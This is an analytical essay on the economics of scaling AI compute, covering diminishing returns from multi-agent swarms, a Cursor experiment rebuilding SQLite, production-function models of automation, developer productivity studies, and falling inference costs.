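Naam, the futurist whose ranking of returns appears in the first section, argued in October 2026 that extra agents speed up work but add little on harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to gains that are logarithmic or weaker, meaning each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the one before. He doubts that millions or billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He admits the data are thin and the returns could change.

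Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support his view. According to Understanding AI's summary of the model's system card, performance improved most between one agent and ten, and much less beyond that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. But the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly added speed.

An older study, *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), found a similar shape for agents arranged in networks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grew, leveling off like the curves fitted to reinforcement learning.

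Copies of one model are also less useful than the same number of different experts, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N agents each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, 100 agents are equivalent to 9.2, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than ten. Different prompts can reduce the correlation, which may be one reason OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches.

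Adding agents can lower accuracy. Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard tested this with the Flag Game, where each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

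The Flag Game has no verifier, so agents can settle a disagreement only by persuading each other. In mathematics, Lean would reject a wrong proof however many agents supported it. The figure of 16 is therefore weak evidence about the best size for a swarm of mathematicians, but splitting into camps is a real danger in work such as legal advice or forecasting, where nobody can check the answer straight away.

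How the agents are organised also matters. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* describes a controlled study that challenges the assumption that more agents are better. An unsigned summary, *Stop Blindly Building AI Swarms*, gives some of the study's figures. A central manager that caught errors before they spread improved performance by 80.9% on the tasks best suited to it. Agents that coordinated without a manager did 9.2% better on web browsing. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, which already had all the earlier steps in its context.

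That last result is consistent with the Navier–Stokes run, even though a proof is a chain of dependent steps. A search for a proof can follow many routes at once, and only the successful route has to be sequential. Swarms are likely to help most when a job requires a lot of searching and the agents can recognise success with little compute.

These experiments support Naam's claim that gains shrink quickly as teams grow. They are weaker support for his pessimism about hard problems, because most of them used tasks far easier than an open problem in mathematics.

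Naam also compares the measured gains with models of AI progress in which doubling the number of researchers at least doubles their output. But the measured gains are in test scores, which are not the same as the amount of research done. In the example of the three ideas, success on one proof stops rising at about 1,000 copies, yet ten teams of that size could work on ten different proofs.

### Building a database with a swarm

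Better-organised agents can do much more with the same number of tokens. In July 2026 Cursor asked an old and a new version of its swarm to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor withheld the original code, the tests and internet access, then graded the results on millions of database queries.

Both versions used the same models and had four hours. Lin reports that the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. The new swarm later reached 100% with every set of models.

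The old swarm was much busier than the new one but did worse, so measuring output in tokens or lines of code would have favored it. With xAI's Grok 4.5, its agents saved changes to the code about 70 times as often as the new swarm's. They had more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor stopped the run, while the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in its full four hours. In one file, 1,173 agents collided 7,771 times. With another pair of models, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

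The choice of models greatly affected the cost. Using GPT-5.5 for every agent cost $10,565, of which the workers accounted for $9,373. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 to do the work produced similar quality for $1,339, of which the workers accounted for $411. Lin argues that few moments in a large project need the best model, and that a cheap one can follow instructions once a planner has made them explicit.

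A planner with a higher price per token did not help. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost slightly less as a planner than Opus 4.8 because it wrote far fewer tokens. But the workers it directed used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, and the whole run cost substantially more. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a finished job.

Cursor has a financial interest in these results, since it sells both the coding tools and Composer. Lin gives one result for each combination of models, so luck may explain some of the differences between combinations. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, even though Cursor withheld it during the test.

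Cursor did not vary the number of agents, which is the more serious gap for the claim about returns. It ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each on its own to compare costs, but graded that work only informally, and Lin expects that both did well. The experiment shows that a well-organised swarm is cheaper and better than a badly organised one, but not that the job needed a swarm.

### Training models to cooperate

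Most studies of team size used models trained to work alone. Brown says messages from other agents used to distract such models. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for exchanging messages and rewards for reaching goals together. If swarms turn out to be a new way to scale, as Understanding AI considers possible, curves measured on earlier models could understate what swarms will do.

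Models have already learned to do some of the organising that people used to do for them. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* is by someone who teaches managers and had expected getting agents to work as a group to require careful design, much like building a company. He now thinks he was wrong, because newer models organise the work themselves. Cursor's experience is less clear-cut, since its engineers had to build many of the rules that kept planners and workers from interfering with each other.

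Brown has more reason than most to promote swarms, but he gives them little credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, and credited the strength of the underlying model instead. Understanding AI takes him to mean that one copy might have found the proof eventually and that the swarm found it sooner. On that reading, Brown and Naam largely agree about how much extra agents help today, though they could still disagree about how much training will increase that benefit.

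The best evidence that teams of agents can do more than single agents comes from a September 2026 paper by scientists at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher on certain tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The results cover only a few tests, so they show that teams can sometimes do more, but not how the advantage grows from ten agents to 10,000.

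Training could also reduce how much agents interfere with each other. If it raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8, a swarm of 10,000 copies would work about 1,600 times as fast as one copy, instead of 250 times. It would need about six times as much compute as one copy to solve the same problem, instead of 40 times. That improvement would make much larger swarms worth paying for, although the time saved on any single problem could never exceed the time one copy would have taken.

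## Many copies on separate jobs

Copies that work on unrelated jobs avoid nearly all the losses of a swarm. A thousand copies processing invoices for a thousand companies never need to exchange messages, wait for each other or merge their results. Doubling the compute therefore doubles the number of copies and the work they do. This is the strongest case for unbounded returns, because it doesn't require models to get better.

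Economists call a version of this the replication argument. A second factory with the same machines and number of workers as the first should produce as much. In the past, investors could add machines much faster than they could add workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to do people's jobs would remove this limit, since investors could then buy labour the way they buy machines.

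Buyers give the first copies their most valuable work, so later jobs are worth less than earlier ones, whereas the argument depends on them being worth the same. Many jobs also need something that AI can't supply, such as a building site or a customer's attention, and extra copies are less useful when it is scarce.

### How much the next copy adds

A standard economic formula captures both effects:

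Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the value of output, and K is the amount of AI labour, counted in copies. L is everything AI cannot supply, fixed here at 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily K can replace L. The two are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one limits output.

With L at 1, the formula simplifies as follows:

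- At elasticity 0.5 (ρ = −1), Y = 2K/(K + 1).
- At elasticity 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0), Y = √K.
- At elasticity 2 (ρ = 0.5), Y = 0.25 × (√K + 1)².

The table gives output and, after the semicolon, the slope of the curve. When there are already many copies, the slope is roughly the output that one more copy adds.

| Copies | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 0.5 | 1; 0.5 | 1; 0.5 |
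| 10 | 1.82; 0.017 | 3.16; 0.16 | 4.33; 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.98; 0.0002 | 10; 0.05 | 30.3; 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.998; 0.000002 | 31.6; 0.016 | 266; 0.26 |

At elasticity 0.5, output never exceeds 2. At elasticity 1, output grows without limit, but each extra copy adds less, approaching zero, so buyers eventually stop at any fixed price. At elasticity 2, each extra copy always adds more than 0.25. If copies cost less than 0.25, buyers never stop, and returns are economically unbounded. If copies cost 0.30, buyers stop at 25 copies.

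The elasticity also determines whether total spending rises or falls when copies become cheaper. If a copy costs 0.05 and the elasticity is 0.5, buyers want about five copies and spend 0.27 in total. If the price falls to 0.005, they want 19 copies but spend only 0.095, so the seller loses nearly two-thirds of its revenue. At elasticity 1, the same price cut raises purchases from 100 copies to 10,000 and total spending from 5 to 50.

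The ceiling of 2 comes from giving AI labour half the weight in the formula. At elasticity 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − w), where w is the weight of AI labour. With a weight of 2%, even infinite AI labour raises output by only 2%. With a weight of 90%, output can rise tenfold, and with 99%, a hundredfold. Once copies are plentiful, a developer therefore gains far more by training a model that can do more kinds of work than by running more copies of the old one.

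People can also move from automated work to the work that remains. If that doubles L, the ceiling doubles as well.

### Whether anything stays scarce

Doubling both K and L doubles output at any elasticity, so the limits in the table exist only because L is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu consider what happens if AI can do human work in general, so that investment can increase labour as well as machines.

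One of their models assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and other capital, and no technological progress. If s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, output grows by more than 30% a year when the cost of an AI worker is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimated cost is about $15,000 per worker, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough, and many countries have saved that much. The required saving rate is very sensitive to the cost. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to save 46% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to save all of it.

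The $15,000 figure assumes software as efficient as the brain. The model also leaves out land and energy, which Erdil and Besiroglu list among the inputs that could limit growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in any estimate.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) expects scarce inputs to matter for much longer. He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of them. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise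 growth above the roughly 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), with an elasticity between tasks below 1. They find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to a summary from Princeton (2026). Even so, in one of their projections, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, as Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Spread over 14 years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

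In their fastest scenario, growth instead reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Much of this disagreement is therefore about timing. Someone can accept that tasks are complements and still expect very fast growth if they think AI will take over the remaining tasks soon enough.

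In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and output becomes linear in compute and labour. Some supplementary work may stay with people without slowing growth. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that the economy could keep growing without many of today's jobs, which may never be automated.

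If output is linear in compute, each new chip adds the same amount, so returns are unbounded as long as a chip costs less than it adds. But Restrepo gets this result by assuming that compute can do every essential task, and Jones doubts that it will be able to soon. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that it ever will. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. History is weak evidence here, because no earlier machine could take on new kinds of work as broadly as AI might.

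### From written code to released software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and public records show each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared their output over the next 30 weeks.

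The table shows the increases in weeks 21 to 30. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs code while the developer watches. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the main code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
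| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work without supervision added another 34% to commits. Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of all three kinds of tool to get their headline figures of 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because unsupervised agents can't issue releases themselves, and the team could not estimate how much these agents contributed to releases indirectly. Without them, the increase in commits is about 140%, still far more than 30%.

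Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, the team ran the same analysis on two other products. Adopting a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting increase of 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the AI effect on commits, but probably not most of it.

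The team then fitted a production function like the one above to the autocomplete results, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The best fit had an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output. They call this only suggestive because the model is highly simplified and holds human effort fixed.

The fitted values imply a very low ceiling. If A is the factor by which output rises at one stage, output at the next rises by a factor of

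(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Even with infinite code, the number of files could rise by only 59%. Applying the formula at each later stage gives 32% more commits, 20% more pull requests, 14% more projects and 9.5% more releases. With the actual 228% increase in code, the formula gives 9.1% more releases. By this estimate, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the benefit possible from faster code-writing alone.

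Supervised agents exceeded that ceiling, with 20% more releases, because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The ceiling therefore applied only to a tool that helped with one stage.

Releases are useful only if people want them. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents spread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the App Store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

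The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The store data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where agents could be adding more value.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Inside a company, researchers can also see what the tools cost. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and based its estimates on the 564 with at least three active months.

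Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates are not clearly different from zero.

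The company gave developers unlimited use of the tools and had many recent projects to use them on. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. They also looked for signs that developers were gaming the target. Pull requests became larger, when splitting up work would have made them smaller, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly token spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose by a factor of about 20, from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose by a factor of about 1.7. If output follows a power law in spending, the exponent is about 0.18.

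Even so, the extra spending may have been a bargain. Going from about 26 pull requests to 44 cost an extra $814 a month, or $45 per additional pull request. At an illustrative salary of $250,000, the developer's own time had cost about $800 per pull request in July. The $45 excludes payments for Cursor and the time people spend reviewing and directing the agents. It is also correct only if AI caused the whole increase. If AI caused half of it, the figure would be $90.

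On the same curve, another twentyfold increase in spending would cost about $17,000 a month per developer and raise output to about 75 pull requests. Each additional pull request would then cost about $525 in tokens, compared with about $470 of the developer's salary for each one in April. The company could therefore have good reason to make the first increase but not the second, unless better models or cheaper tokens changed the curve.

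### Profits across many firms

Higher output at one firm doesn't show whether customers will pay for it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by McKinsey, a consulting firm, in which 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large organisations using agents widely in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40%.

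The 37% is the share of organisations reporting any gain, so it could stay flat even if the gains grew. But if they had grown a lot, more organisations should have reported both that AI provided at least 5% of earnings and that its value was significant. The share that did stayed at about 6%. All these figures are respondents' own judgements, and few companies can measure what their earnings would have been without AI.

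About one in five respondents said that the cost of running AI had limited their organisation's use of it. Organisations reporting the largest gains were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents. This is consistent with heavy users reaching a point where additional tokens cost more than they are worth, but fixed budgets could also explain it. Still, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to increase investment in AI over the next year.

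### Lasting limits and slow adjustment

The profits may be weak because organisations take a long time to change. A study by He and colleagues compares AI with the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised work and trained people. At the company they studied, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. But successful projects may also give managers the confidence to redesign more.

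Demirer and colleagues credit better models more than developers' learning. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. There was no such later rise among early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study. In their own data, He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because developers were using the tools more heavily just as the new models arrived.

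Automation can quickly relieve a human bottleneck, as it did in code review at the same company. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. The study could not measure slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. If such damage is serious, later repair work will offset part of the company's extra output.

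Estimates of elasticity from the first months of adoption are therefore a poor guide to the long run. The figure of 0.25 comes from autocomplete users 21 to 30 weeks after they started, when they still had most of the same colleagues and procedures. Over ten years, a firm can change its procedures, replace old code and choose projects that suit AI. At the company in He's study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the gain in older ones was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

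Limits outside the firm will probably last longer. A better model can help a company review code, but it can't give people more hours to use new apps. Businesses don't face that limit when they write software for themselves, and 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product because agents could help build it in-house. That saves the price of the product, but a firm can save it only once, no matter how many more copies it runs.

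## Whether better answers are worth their rising cost

Buyers may run out of jobs for extra copies of today's models, but a better model can do jobs that today's can't. If those jobs are valuable enough, more compute could keep paying for itself even though each improvement costs far more than the last. Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) sets out this argument.

Altman accepts that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. He also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and he holds that as intelligence rises in equal steps, its value to society rises faster than exponentially. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

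The argument depends on Altman's claim about value, for which he offers no measurements. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that works like a fairly junior colleague on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then a million of them. But the value of a million such agents would come mostly from their number, so the example is little evidence of how much more a cleverer agent would be worth.

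### How fast value has to grow

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value of a developer's output by m. If one unit of compute produces value V0, then C units produce

V = V0 × C^α, where α = log10 m

If each unit of compute costs p, the total cost is p × C. When m is 10, α is 1, and value grows as fast as cost. When m is above 10, value grows faster than cost, so every further tenfold increase in compute adds more value than it costs, and there is no best place to stop.

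When m is below 10, each unit adds less than the one before. The developer should stop where the next unit adds exactly what it costs, which is where αV0 × C^(α − 1) = p. Solving for C gives the best amount of compute:

C* = (αV0/p)^(1/(1 − α))

The table uses a V0 of $10 million and a p of $1 million.

| m | α | Best spending | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | $4.8 million | $16 million |
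| 3 | 0.48 | $20 million | $42 million |
| 5 | 0.70 | $640 million | $910 million |
| 6 | 0.78 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| 7 | 0.85 | $960 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 0.90 | $7 quadrillion | $8 quadrillion |

Returns are literally unbounded only if m is at least 10 at every scale. The difference between 8 and 10 would not matter to a developer in practice, because at 8 the best budget is many times the output of the world economy. If m is 3, the same developer should stop spending at $20 million.

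Small errors in estimating m are expensive. A developer who believes m is 7 and spends $960 billion will get only about $450 billion back if m is really 6.

"Super-exponential" value means that m itself keeps rising. If m were 2 for the first tenfold increase, then 4, 8 and 16, value would fall behind cost for three steps and then start to catch up. If m does keep rising, it eventually passes 10, however low it starts, so Altman's argument implies unbounded returns.

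### Answers that are worthless until they are right

Some answers have almost no value until they are correct. A proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem, and a company can't ship a program that crashes when it opens. In such cases, value can jump while quality improves only gradually, which seems to support Altman's view.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of an error at each step of the earlier 100-step job, in which every step has to be right.

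| Compute | Errors per step | Jobs done correctly | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% | |
| 10 | 4% | 1.7% | 71 times |
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 7.9 times |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% | 2.8 times |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 61% | 1.7 times |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 78% | 1.3 times |

If every correct job is worth the same, the last column is m. It starts far above 10, so the first tenfold increase raises value by a larger factor than cost for anyone who can recognise the correct jobs. But m falls at every step and ends up close to 1, because the share of jobs done correctly can't exceed 100%. A threshold produces a burst of value, and a developer who measured m during the burst would badly overestimate m for the next tenfold increase.

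To keep m high, a developer needs a supply of harder jobs, each kind worth more than the last. If the jobs that become possible with each tenfold increase are worth w times those from the previous increase, m settles at about w. If w is 3, for example, total value grows from 1 to 4, 13, 40 and 121, and the ratio between successive totals approaches 3. Unbounded returns would require w to be about 10.

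Altman suggests that such jobs might come from science, where he thinks faster progress may matter more than all of AI's other effects. A cure for a common disease is worth much more than a well-written email, so this could keep m above 10 for a few steps. It's harder to see how it could last, since four tenfold steps would take a business from $10 billion a year to $100 trillion, roughly the world's present output. After that, m could stay at 10 only if AI made the economy about ten times larger with every step.

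A model that falls just short of a required standard can also be close to becoming much more valuable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the top two on Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An employer who wants to hand over such work completely would so far have gained nothing from years of rising scores, but might gain a great deal from the next improvement. In practice, work below the standard still has some value, because a person can often correct a flawed draft faster than they could write one.

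### Estimating m from prices

A developer could measure m most cleanly by giving comparable groups of customers models built with different amounts of compute and recording how much more the customers with the better models earn. Market prices are a rough substitute for this experiment.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the list prices of several hundred models with capability scores estimated from benchmark results. Capability is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely models differ. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much per token in the earliest 13-month period and about 1.9 times as much in the latest.

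This looks like evidence against a rising m, but the result depends on which benchmarks go into the score. Six of them showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. When Zhu left them out, the premium for a more capable model rose instead, from about 1.3 times to 1.6 times. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the gaps between their scores did, and the premium depends on those gaps.

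Prices are also a poor measure of value. Competition can push the price of an answer far below what it is worth to the buyer, and developers may sell many more tokens from a better model at the same price. At a premium of 1.9 times per standard deviation of capability, a model would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations more capable to sell for ten times as much per token, which is two and a half times the average improvement in the models on sale between January 2025 and July 2026. So tokens from better models seem to sell for far less than an m of 10 would suggest, though developers could still make up the difference by selling more of them.

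### The hourly cost of long tasks

Wages are another way to value better models, at least for work that people already do. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examines what agents cost per hour of that human time.

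If costs grow faster than horizons, record horizons become less and less relevant to employers. Ord compares these records to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

METR runs each agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than the agent needed to reach that level, so its total spending is not a reliable measure of what the performance costs. Ord instead used a METR chart of time horizon against spending, published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The line for humans is nearly straight, while the lines for agents eventually flatten.

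For each agent, Ord found the "sweet spot", where its cost per hour of human work is lowest. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. At their sweet spots, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with at least $120 for a human software engineer.

Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its curve flattened, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. These prices are for attempts, and half of the attempts fail. If an employer can spot the failures and try again with the same odds, each success costs twice as much on average.

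If a task is worth what a person would charge for it, its value is proportional to its length, and these figures give a value for m. In that case, m is 10 when ten times the spending makes the horizon ten times as long. An agent's sweet spot is exactly where m drops below 10. The average return peaks there, but the return on each extra dollar has already begun to fall, so diminishing returns set in earlier than Ord says. At his saturation point, m is only about 1.3. For GPT-5, going from 45-minute tasks to two-hour tasks raised the cost of an attempt from about $10 to $240, or 25-fold. The tasks were 2.7 times as long, which gives an m of about 2.

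Wages may understate the value of an agent that can do long tasks. A manager who can hand an agent a week's work doesn't have to divide it into pieces and check each one, and some tasks may be impossible for any person at any wage. But where a person could do the same job, the employer has no reason to pay more for an agent than that person would charge.

Altman's argument looks weakest when applied to the return on giving one trained model more inference compute. Training a better model improves its answers at every level of inference compute, and the cost of training doesn't recur with every task.

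Ord also compared the agents with each other and found that those with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the sample is small and he didn't plot costs against release dates. He also suspects that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, which might be several times cheaper. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows the same tendency, although OpenAI's models stand out less on it.

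### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

The models in Ord's comparison were all among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI replied that this misses how the cost of reaching any given level of capability later falls, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

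If costs fall at the faster end of Epoch's range, work that costs $50,000 to do with AI this year will cost $5,000 next year and $500 the year after. Some of the saving comes from better chips. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and teach models to reason more briefly. Epoch expects limits to these savings, because a model can probably become too small for general agentic work, and models trained by imitation seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

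Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both falling and rising costs in the same data. They calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The table covers the models with the best scores for their price. An interval that starts below 1 means the cost may have risen.

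| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next record takes 100 times as much inference, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

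Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much of the progress remained when they held spending constant. On the science questions, about half remained among the models that offered the best value. Holding spending constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. They suggest that RL may have improved those skills without directly raising the cost of inference. Even so, the cost of a record score rose on all three benchmarks.

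Epoch AI's more recent estimate is of a faster fall in price. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, covers five benchmarks and puts the fall at about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the same report, OpenAI's o3 could answer science questions with about 81% accuracy for an average of 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

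The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year at those rates, the cost would fall about 75-fold and 5-fold. The report's caveats are that developers may train models specifically for these tests, and that real customers don't switch models every time a cheaper one appears.

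The prices customers pay seem to have fallen much more slowly. Zhu estimates that the price of a token of constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate shows no fall from January to July 2026. The list price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. Even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level.

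Newer models may need fewer tokens per answer, which would explain part of the gap between Zhu's figures and Epoch's. Zhu tried to test this by estimating the price of a completed task, but withdrew the result published in August when revising the paper in November. The revised estimates don't show whether that price rose or fell. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's figures, too few to confirm or refute those figures.

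Epoch's figure therefore better estimates what a determined buyer can save on a task that resembles a benchmark, while Zhu's is closer to what buyers across the whole market experience.

### What cheaper compute does to the best budget

In the formula for C*, a fall in the cost of a given capability works like a fall in p, as long as it applies equally at every level. The table shows the effect of cutting p from $1 million to $100,000 while V0 stays at $10 million.

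| m | Best spending before | Best spending after | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.8 million | $13 million | 27 times |
| 3 | $20 million | $160 million | 82 times |
| 5 | $640 million | $134 billion | 2,100 times |

On the log-linear value curve in the first section, cheaper compute didn't change the best budget, because every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of dollars. Here each tenfold increase multiplies value, so the best budget grows as compute gets cheaper, and at an m of 5 it grows enormously. It's still finite, because once the developer reaches the new optimum, the next dollar spent again returns exactly a dollar, and the one after that returns less. This holds however far p falls, as long as m is below 10 and compute isn't free.

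This also means Altman doesn't need super-exponential value to justify rising investment. If prices fall tenfold every year and m is only 3, the best budget grows about eightfold every year. Frontier training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to other Epoch research that Hindustan Times cites. If the effective price of compute fell fivefold a year, an m of about 2.7 would justify that pace. Investors could therefore be right to keep spending more each year even though returns are bounded at any given time. Further increases would stop being worthwhile once prices stopped falling.

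All of this assumes that V0 stays the same while p falls, which is doubtful because a developer's rivals get cheaper compute too. The best amount of compute, C*, depends only on the ratio of V0 to p. If p fell tenfold and competition cut what buyers pay for a given answer tenfold too, C* wouldn't change, and the best budget at an m of 5 would shrink from $640 million to $64 million.

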